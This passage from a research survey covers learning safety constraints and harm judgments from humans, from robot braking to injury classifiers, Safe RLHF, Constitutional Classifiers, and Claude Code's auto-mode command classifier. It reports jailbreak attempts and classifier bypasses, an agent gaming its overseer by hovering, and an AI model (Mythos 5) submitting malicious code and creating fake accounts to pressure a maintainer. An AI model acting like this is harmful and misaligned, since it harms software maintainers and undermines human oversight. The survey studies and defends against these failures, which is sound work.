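The learned constraints resembled the computed sets. The set was almost the same as the obstacle for the agile car and clearly larger for the sluggish one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in coverage, since they had to train a whole policy for each task and so could include only a limited number of tasks. They also suggest that researchers had assumed constraint inference recovers the failure set because earlier experiments commonly used agile systems, for which the inferred set is nearly the same as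 the failure set.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses this result to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's action as little as possible to keep the system safe. Like a blocker, a safety filter has to act before failure becomes inevitable, so it needs the larger set. Yang and Sibai used a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, trained a filter on those labels, and compared it with a filter trained on the true labels. The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that succeeded.

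| System | Learned labels: collision / success | True labels: collision / success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

For the pendulum, the constraint correctly marked most of the states that lead to failure, as the theorem predicts. For the robot that can stop instantly, it marked the obstacle correctly but also marked distant areas that no demonstration had visited. The quadrotor is the most complicated of the four systems, and its filter learned from only 60 demonstrations. A slower version of the training reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%, still far higher than with the true labels.

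### Using one machine's constraint on another

A constraint that fits one machine can be wrong for another. If the agile car obeys the sluggish car's constraint, it drives too cautiously. At 10 metres from the wall it could safely drive at 10 m/s, but the constraint limits it to 6.3 m/s, the highest speed from which the sluggish car could stop in that distance. At every distance, the limit is 37% below what the agile car's brakes allow. If there are several obstacles, the enlarged forbidden areas could leave no permitted route.

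When the sluggish car is given the agile car's constraint, the result depends on how it uses the constraint. Suppose the sluggish car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The constraint permits this, because the agile car needs only 10 metres to stop. But if the sluggish car plans ahead, it will find that even full braking brings it to 3.3 metres from the wall at 5.8 m/s, where the agile car could only just stop, and then into forbidden states. The planner must therefore rule out the starting state. The same calculation rules out every distance below 25 metres at this speed, which is exactly the distance the sluggish car needs to stop.

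This holds whenever the sluggish machine's inevitable-failure set contains the agile machine's. A sluggish car outside its own set can act to stay outside it, which also keeps it outside the agile car's smaller set. Qadri and colleagues reach this conclusion for a machine so agile that its set equals the failure set. But they also conclude that a moderately agile machine's constraint would make a sluggish machine too cautious. The braking example contradicts that conclusion, which also doesn't follow from their own assumption that the sets are nested.

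The sluggish car can crash if it uses the agile car's constraint as a last-moment blocker, which checks only the next action, as in the Atari experiments. At 10 m/s, the blocker does nothing until the car is 10 metres from the wall. The car then brakes at 2 m/s² and hits the wall at 7.7 m/s.

The same problem can occur with a single machine. If a person demonstrates with an empty delivery robot, the learned constraint will reflect the stopping distance of an empty robot. A blocker based on this constraint would act too late if the robot were carrying a heavy load or the floor were wet.

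### Constraints and rewards in new environments

A program can learn a reward correction instead of an explicit constraint. The correction is a penalty that is added to the task reward and makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two transfer. Corrections are easier to learn. In the paper's analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraints by a factor of 1/(1 - γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

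But a correction can stop working when the rewards change. In their example, one path earns 2 and passes through an unsafe state, while a safe path earns 1. The demonstrator takes the safe path. A correction of -1.2 at the unsafe state explains this choice, because it reduces the unsafe path's total to 0.8. Suppose the unsafe path earns 2.2 in a new environment and the safe path earns 0.8. With the same correction, the unsafe path earns 1.0, so the agent takes it. A constraint that forbids the unsafe state rules out that path whatever it earns.

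Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the agent from any state-action pair that is a violation in both the training and test environments. This guarantee doesn't hold for soft constraints. They also tested reward corrections and constraints in four small grid worlds. Between training and testing, the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. The reward corrections led to unsafe policies, while the constraints kept the agents safe and let them earn about as much as the demonstrator.

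These tests changed the rewards a lot and the dynamics only slightly. An agent that moves one square at a time has no stopping distance, so it can avoid a forbidden square at the last moment unless a random move takes it there. The guarantee doesn't help the sluggish car either, since states between 10 and 25 metres from the wall are violations only for that car. The experiments therefore support using an explicit constraint when the goals change, but they don't show that it will work on a machine with weaker brakes. Another theorem by Yue and colleagues bounds the reward lost in a new environment, and the bound loosens as the dynamics become less similar to the original ones.

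Learned rewards have a similar problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many reward functions explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Picking one arbitrarily often fails, and planning for the worst one can be too cautious. They propose averaging the rewards that fit. This is a reasonable compromise, but it adds no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

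Even before any transfer, the range of constraints consistent with a demonstrator's behaviour depends on how actions change the state, as Yue, Li and Liu (2024) show in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They leave out states in which every action violates the constraint, because the demonstrator has no policy there for a constraint to explain.

### Separating the rule from the physics

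A learned constraint combines a judgment about which outcomes are unacceptable, such as hitting a wall, with facts about the machine's dynamics, such as how quickly it can brake. If we could recover the judgment alone, we could calculate the stopping distance for each machine from its own dynamics. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

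In the braking example, intersecting the constraints would produce the agile car's constraint, so the sluggish car's demonstrations would add nothing. The combined constraint is closer to the true failure set than each car's own constraint only if the cars have different strengths. If one car brakes well and another steers well, a state stays forbidden only if neither car could escape from it. But if any one constraint wrongly omits a state, the combined constraint omits it too, so errors could accumulate. Qadri and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

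Research on rewards has gone further. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier proofs that demonstrations under just two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity in a learned reward. Its algorithm chooses the dynamics under which the next demonstration would be most informative. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. A robotics laboratory could apply this approach to constraints by changing a robot's load or the floor's friction between demonstrations.

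Another option is to limit what the constraint can depend on. A driver who stops just before a wall passes through every distance from it, at lower and lower speeds. If the constraint can depend on distance but not speed, these demonstrations show that every distance above zero is allowed, so only the wall itself is forbidden. The machine must then plan ahead to brake in time, because the constraint doesn't forbid approaching the wall too fast to stop. If the driver always stops three metres short, the constraint forbids those three metres too.

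This may explain why some experiments do recover the true constraint. Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit and a boundary line by letting the constraint depend only on speed or only on position. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, fixed the form of the constraint in advance and estimated a single number from one demonstration. For a simulated running robot that must not go further back than -3, they estimated -2.98. Their estimate was exact for a quadcopter and close for a swimming robot (0.048 instead of 0.04). For a four-legged robot, whose demonstrations fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well, they estimated -2.05 instead of -3.

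Knowing how the demonstrator turns a constraint into actions also helps. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots infer each other's constraints by watching actions that have passed through a safety filter. They can work backwards from the action to the constraint because they know how such a filter works, and Nguyen and colleagues prove when this succeeds.

When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use a neural network and a learned model of the dynamics. They simulate small changes to the demonstrated actions and keep the changed sequences that would have a higher total reward than the original, including the reward the system could still get afterwards. In the ideal version, a sequence that ends in a state where failure is inevitable counts as worthless, so a sequence with a higher reward must contain an actual violation. This would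 separate actual violations from states where failure is inevitable but has not yet happened. In practice, they estimate the later reward from safe demonstrations, which contain no states where failure is inevitable, and they train the network to give each kept sequence as a whole a high average score.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden areas this method learned and the true ones averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method that also used unsafe data averaged 0.43. But the overlap was measured only for a robot at rest. A robot at rest outside an obstacle can stay there, so at zero speed the failure set and the inevitable-failure set are the same. The test therefore can't show whether the network learned only the walls or also the stopping distances.

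## How are human judgments of harm built into language models and their agents?

A language model acts by producing text, either a reply to a user or, when the model works as an agent, a command that a computer carries out. Harm in text has no simple measure like the distance from a wall, so developers again rely on people to judge it. Some use these judgments to train a separate classifier that works like the blocker in the Atari games, while others use them to train the language model itself.

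### Filtering stories for injury

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to build human judgments of harm into a language model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a story generator that never describes a character being injured. The generator received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote one more. A classifier scored how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury, and if the score was too high, the generator wrote another.

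Paid contractors read each snippet (the three sentences plus the continuation) and labeled it injurious, non-injurious or unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious. The first training set had 166,210 snippets, about 10% of them injurious.

The researchers then looked for the lowest threshold that barely affected story quality. It was about 0.2%, so the system rejected even a sentence with an injury score of 0.3%. On a test set of 100,033 new snippets, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious ones and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. A story generator can work with this many false rejections because it can replace a rejected sentence by generating another. Raters who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

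Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%. In the test set, this is one injury in about 37,000 accepted snippets. At the same rate, 100 million accepted outputs would contain about 2,700 injuries.

Such rare misses are hard to find by random sampling, so the researchers also used adversarial training, in which people search for examples that the classifier gets wrong and the classifier then trains on them. After three rounds, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new failure with a software tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But adversarial training showed no benefit on the ordinary test set, where the classifier trained without it also missed only two injuries.

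The team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher took about 40 minutes to construct a snippet with an explicit, violent death that scored below the threshold. The small classifier had not really learned from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of them, although most were injurious. The contractors had also produced mostly borderline cases, which taught the classifier little about blatant ones. The team suspected much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the adversarial examples.

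The team also came to doubt its choice of task. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. The researchers worried most about catastrophes that require skill, such as breaking into a data centre, and a model capable of that would probably understand what it was doing.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

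A filter leaves the language model behind it unchanged. To change the model, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce replies with a high predicted reward. The usual formula for the prediction, called the Bradley-Terry model, is:

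P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) - R(A)))

If A has a reward R of 3 and B has a reward of 1, people should prefer A 88% of the time.

A single preference between two replies combines judgments of helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to commit a murder, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so the person comparing them has to decide which matters more. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected the two judgments separately in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the replies to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

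The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful replies. The cost model needs the labels because rankings only show how replies compare with each other. Costs of 5 and 3 fit a ranking as well as costs of 1 and -1. The labels fix the zero point by pushing the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe replies below it. The developers need this zero point to set a meaningful limit on cost.

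Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee and limited the average cost instead. During training, the language model maximises

reward - λ × cost

The weight λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The fear factor in a fear model serves the same purpose, but the designer has to choose its value. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, and none of them balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one.

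Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new questions that still drew harmful replies. On test questions that included many chosen to provoke harmful replies, the crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

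Crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly more often when they answered separate questions about helpfulness and safety. They agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of the safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The cost model therefore learned from judgments on which people often disagreed. In the last round, it matched the safety labels in 86% of test cases.

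A limit on the average cost is also a weak protection against catastrophes. If 98 replies each have a cost of -1 and two have a cost of 20, the average is -0.58, so the model meets a limit of zero despite two very harmful replies. Much of the later work tries to fix this. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. For any cost level, the new model must exceed it no more often than the reference model does. The two replies at 20 would break this rule if the reference model never went above 10. However, the rule protects less if the reference model itself often does harm.

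The Bradley-Terry formula can cause a similar problem earlier, when the costs are learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows that the formula tends to produce symmetric cost distributions even when the true distribution has a long tail of very bad outcomes. The estimated average cost is then too low, and an unsafe policy can appear safe. The proposed remedy changes the training so that the learned costs can also have a long tail, and it improved safety on standard control benchmarks.

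Other follow-ups deal with the guarantee or the training procedure:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the trained model to meet the cost limit with high probability, because the original method offers no such assurance.
- *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides two training algorithms with proofs that they converge.
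- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is producing its reply.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images.

A guarantee about the learned cost is still only as reliable as the cost model. The method also requires people to label safety separately from helpfulness. Lin and Brown (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* by pooling preferences from many users.

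### Written rules instead of labels

People can also write down what counts as harmful and let a language model produce the labelled examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They were mainly concerned with information that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The written rules, called a constitution, list both forbidden and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, they forbid activities such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, but permit others such as explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The permitted categories keep the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemicals.

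A language model without safety training writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other steps translate and rephrase these examples to add variety. The examples train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier learns from a single label for each complete text, but it makes a new prediction after every token (a word or part of a word). Much like a fear model, it estimates from the unfinished text whether the complete text will be harmful, so it can stop a reply partway through.

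When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than hiring people to label thousands of cases. But nobody judges each example, so if the rules leave something out, or the language model misreads them, the classifiers will learn the mistake.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get past an early version of a model protected by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of estimated effort, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and refused over 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. The evidence from human attackers therefore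 comes from a stricter system than the practical one.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely closed this gap. Their classifiers judge a reply together with the question that led to it. The first classifier, which reads the language model's internal activity and uses very little compute, checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check, so that stage can be cautious. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million; the earlier figure corresponds to 3,800 in a million. In more than 1,700 hours of human testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers.

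Such tests can't show that no attack exists. An intermediate version also survived the organised testing in this sense, but experts outside that programme later got past it with considerable effort and automated tools.

Writing the rules is itself a lot of work. The constitution for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier that covers many kinds of harm, has 46 files with 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Seventeen of the files describe only harmless content. The entries for harmful content also list similar but legitimate uses, so people still have to decide what separates the two, but they do so for each category rather than each case.

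### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's rules on weapons apply to every user. But when an agent works on someone's computer, the same command can be routine or destructive depending on what that person wanted.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without a check. A classifier decides on everything else in the user's place.

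This classifier is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions, which contain more than twenty default rules for blocking and a few exceptions. The rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data elsewhere and switching off security logs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If its answer is to block, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system asks the user.

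Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

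In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A blocker for a coding agent therefore has to work out what the particular user has permitted, as well as what is dangerous. The delivery robot's blocker can learn a fixed set of bad states, because the edge of the stairwell is dangerous whoever sent the parcel.

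Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. When Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also made some actions, including sending secrets outside, impossible to approve in auto mode. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule is close to the original idea of a catastrophe as something unacceptable under any circumstances.

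Human approval turned out to be a weak standard of comparison. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic also sells the product. Still, the decline is a warning for any method that learns from human approvals, because many of those approvals would come from people who had stopped reading.

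A programmer asked to approve dozens of different commands has a much harder job than the Atari overseers, who watched for one known kind of catastrophe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The classifier did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous permissions. Many of these actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Ambiguous consent is also the classifier's main weakness in Anthropic's own data, so the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what they allow.

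### Recognising harm without avoiding it

During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were not real, but it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

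The injury classifier failed partly because it was too small to understand the text. Mythos 5 often identified the harm correctly and attacked anyway, so better recognition alone would not have stopped it. A separate check that blocks any command it classifies as harmful is therefore useful even when the agent can judge harm well. The incident did not test how well such a check works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off for the evaluation.

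## How much about human values does an intervention reveal?

When an overseer blocks an action, a model can learn that the action was unacceptable in that situation, and it may also learn something about what the overseer wants in other situations. The value content of an intervention is how much it narrows down what people want beyond the case they judged. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) proposes a way to measure this.

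### Measuring what interventions leave open

Pronovost and colleagues describe a policy by the share of its time, d(s, a), that it spends taking each action a in each state s, with later steps counting for less. If the overseer intervenes there with probability φ(s, a), the policy's intervention rate is

I = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The policy's average true reward has the same form, with the reward r(s, a) in place of φ(s, a). The agent observes the interventions but not this reward.

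The set of all possible policies is a many-sided solid. Because the intervention rate is linear in d, the policies with the lowest rate make up one of its faces. If the overseer stops every action except the best one, that face is a single point. If the overseer stops only one bad action in one state, the face contains nearly every policy. Policies on this face must also avoid actions that the overseer permits but that make a later intervention unavoidable, just as a safe driver stays out of the inevitable-failure set.

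The measure of informativeness is the largest difference in average true reward between two policies on the face. The smaller this gap, the more informative the interventions. Suppose a spacecraft can land, hover or crash, and these outcomes are worth 1, 0 and -1:

| The overseer stops | Outcomes left | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Landing, hovering, crashing | 2 |
| Crashing | Landing, hovering | 1 |
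| Crashing and hovering | Landing | 0 |
| Crashing and landing | Hovering | 0 |

With a gap of 1, an agent can satisfy the overseer completely and still never land. The last row shows a limit of the measure. An overseer who wrongly stops landings also leaves a gap of 0, because the gap compares only the policies that remain.

Nobody can calculate the gap for a real overseer without knowing the true reward. If hovering were worth 0.9, stopping only crashes would leave a gap of 0.1, but the agent would see the same interventions. The measure is still useful in proofs and in simulations, where the researchers know the reward. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if at least two policies remain, no rule for picking one of them is right for every possible reward. The agent therefore needs other information about the task.

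### The lander that avoided the ground

In one experiment on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land safely, the overseer intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with *RLIF* (2023), a method that learns only to avoid interventions, avoided them by staying away from the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, starts from a prior policy, such as a rough copy of demonstrations. It penalises the agent for interventions and, with a small weight, for departing from the prior. Suppose the prior crashes 60% of the time, lands 30% and hovers 10%. With crashes ruled out, the closest policy to the prior lands 75% of the time and hovers 25%, for an average reward of 0.75. *RLIF* only encourages random choice among the remaining outcomes, so in this example it would land half the time and earn 0.5. If the prior hovered 30% of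 the time and landed 10%, RIFT would earn only 0.25, so a misleading prior can be worse than none.

In the experiment, the RIFT agent learned to land. It also coped much better when interventions came late, which makes it harder to work out which action caused them. These are the success rates:

| Delay before the intervention | *RLIF* | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
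| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |

When the overseer missed 99% of the moments that called for an intervention, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for *RLIF*. But the prior did not make up for everything the overseer left out, and some RIFT agents crashed into the ground when the overseer watched only the craft's horizontal motion.

To check where the improvement came from, the researchers trained a prior on interventions alone. It succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate. The prior helps only if it contains information about the task that the interventions lack. In the main experiments, that information came from demonstrations by a policy trained on the true reward.

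Pronovost and colleagues simulated all their overseers. Most intervened whenever an action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount, which is more consistent than a person would be. The experiments therefore support the theory but don't show how informative human interventions are.

### What a yes/no label leaves out

A blocker's training labels, "block" and "allow", omit several things that people care about.

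Interventions don't show which of two catastrophes is worse. This matters when no safe action is left and the blocker that Saunders and colleagues built lets through the action with the lowest score. The score reflects how strongly an action resembles the blocked examples, not how much harm it would do. A typical-looking minor collision might score 0.99 and an unusual-looking fatal one 0.90, and the blocker would then permit the fatal one.

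The labels also don't show how much risk is acceptable. The delivery robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling on the stairwell route, so the route was worth blocking only if a fall was more than 1,000 times as bad as blocking it. An overseer who makes the same comparison but believes the chance is one in ten will block the route if a fall is more than 10 times as bad. The label is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to separate how likely the person thinks the harm is from how bad they think it would be.

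A block also doesn't show what the person wanted instead, which is why the lander could satisfy its overseer by hovering. It doesn't show the person's reason either, which may be to protect the robot, its parcel or people on the stairs. All three lead to the same block on an ordinary day, but they lead to different decisions when the robot is empty or the stairwell is closed to the public.

In Pong, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so most labels were predictable, and the average label carried at most 0.053 bits of information. The roughly 19,900 labels together carried at most about 1,060 bits, about as much as 130 characters of uncompressed text. This was enough to teach the blocker where the paddle must not go, but too little for a detailed account of what people value.

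### What the timing of interventions adds

The moments when an overseer does nothing are also informative. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that the overseer considers some states and actions good enough and leaves the robot alone there. When the robot leaves this region, the overseer takes over and steers it back. Each intervention then gives three kinds of evidence about a learned cost:

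- Actions well before the takeover were good enough, so their cost should be below a threshold.
- Actions just before the takeover were bad, so their cost should be above the threshold.
- During the takeover, the person's action should cost less than any alternative.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn without hitting anything. The table compares the method with one that copies full demonstrations and one that learns only from the person's corrections.

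| | Human-controlled steps needed | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | Over 1,680 (still collided) | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| Corrections only | 223 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Corrections and timing | 311 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

The car that learned only from corrections weaved from side to side, because most of its examples were sharp recovery manoeuvres. The other car learned from the periods without intervention that smooth driving was acceptable, but it still drove much closer to obstacles than the person did. This is probably because people tolerate a smaller margin than they would choose themselves. Under Spencer and colleagues' assumptions, the absence of an intervention shows what the overseer will accept, but not which of the acceptable options they prefer.

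In simulation, the car also learned most when the overseer was moderately strict. A very strict overseer took over so early that the training data contained few of the car's mistakes, while a very lenient one gave almost no feedback. All of this assumes one consistent, attentive expert. The testers in Anthropic's coding study let 86% of the dangerous commands through, and a method that treats a lack of intervention as approval would learn that those commands were acceptable.

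People can often recognise a bad action without knowing a good one, so the decision to intervene may be more reliable evidence than the correction that follows. *RLIF* therefore models an overseer who may judge the robot better than they can control it. The human study in *Q-OIL* supports this distinction, since all eight participants were less efficient when they intervened than when they demonstrated the task. *MILE* also uses periods without intervention as evidence about the robot's actions.

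### Treating an intervention as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat an intervention as a choice between options, each of which corresponds to something the robot would do. Someone who switches off a robot could have done nothing instead. Doing nothing means that the robot completes its planned trajectory. Switching it off means that the robot stays where it is for the remaining time. If R is the total reward of each trajectory, the probability that the person switches the robot off is

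P(off) = e^(β·R(stop)) / (e^(β·R(stop)) + e^(β·R(continue)))

Scobee and Sastry applied this same choice model to demonstrations. β again sets how reliably the person picks the better option, and the robot can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward.

Suppose someone switches off the delivery robot as it approaches the stairwell. Stopping is worth -5 because the parcel doesn't arrive. The robot starts with three equally likely values for continuing, and β is 1:

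| Value of continuing | Chance that the person switches it off | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| -2 (harmless) | 5% | 2% |
| -20 (bad) | Almost 100% | 49% |
| -2,000 (catastrophic) | Almost 100% | 49% |

The robot can now be fairly sure that continuing would have been harmful, but it has learned almost nothing about how harmful. Switching it off ten more times in the same situation would not help, because a careful person would do so in either of the last two rows. The robot could tell those rows apart only if the person had to choose between continuing and an outcome of intermediate badness, such as one worth -200.

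The conclusion also depends on β. With β = 0.2, which describes a less reliable person, the robot would still give the harmless explanation a 15% probability.

Jeon and colleagues point out that people also choose which type of feedback to give. If the person could have nudged the robot onto another path but switched it off instead, stopping was probably better than any path a nudge could have produced. The same reasoning applies to language. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay still. The hovering lander made a similar mistake when it obeyed the overseer's restriction but didn't do the task.

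This extra information is reliable only if the robot is right about which options the person had. If the person pressed the off switch because it was the only control within reach, the robot would be wrong to infer that a nudge was not good enough. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### Whose judgment does the model copy?

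The blockers in the Atari games imitated two of the study's authors. The two people had little to disagree about, because anyone can see whether a paddle is near the bottom of the screen. Harm to people is harder to judge, and even experts may disagree about it.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

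Much of this disagreement was systematic, with some raters consistently stricter than others and average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches, such as putting safety first, keeping the person engaged or adapting to the person's culture. If one of them gives a reply 1 point and another gives it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view. Three raters can't show how common each approach is, and they judged single replies without the history that a clinician would normally have. But the study shows that shared training and instructions don't guarantee agreement, even where a mistake could be fatal.

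In a larger study, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, together with their prompts, from 637 members of the public in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. The overall agreement score was only 0.24, but the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary images is probably higher. Women gave a higher harm score than men with a probability of 0.55, and Black raters gave a higher one than White raters with a probability of 0.57. These differences are modest, so balancing the groups would not remove most of the disagreement between individuals. The study used a five-point scale and an "unsure" option, which retain some of the information that a yes/no label loses.

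Labellers can also disagree because of mistakes or unclear instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes labellers who misunderstand the task from those who interpret a vague rule differently and those who hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with vague rules, but neither settles a conflict of values. A majority vote doesn't show which of these problems is present.

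To tell them apart, Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each labeller's decisions. The model represents a text by which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, the text contains, and learns which concepts or combinations lead that labeller to mark it unsafe. The models predicted more than 80% of the labels in tests with language models as labellers. When they applied the method to human labels, Oesterling and colleagues found misread instructions, unclear rules and differences between demographic groups. The method recovers part of the reason behind a label without asking the person to explain it, although a concept that predicts a label may not be what the person had in mind. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, also treats disagreement as useful information.

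### Learning what a crowd agrees on

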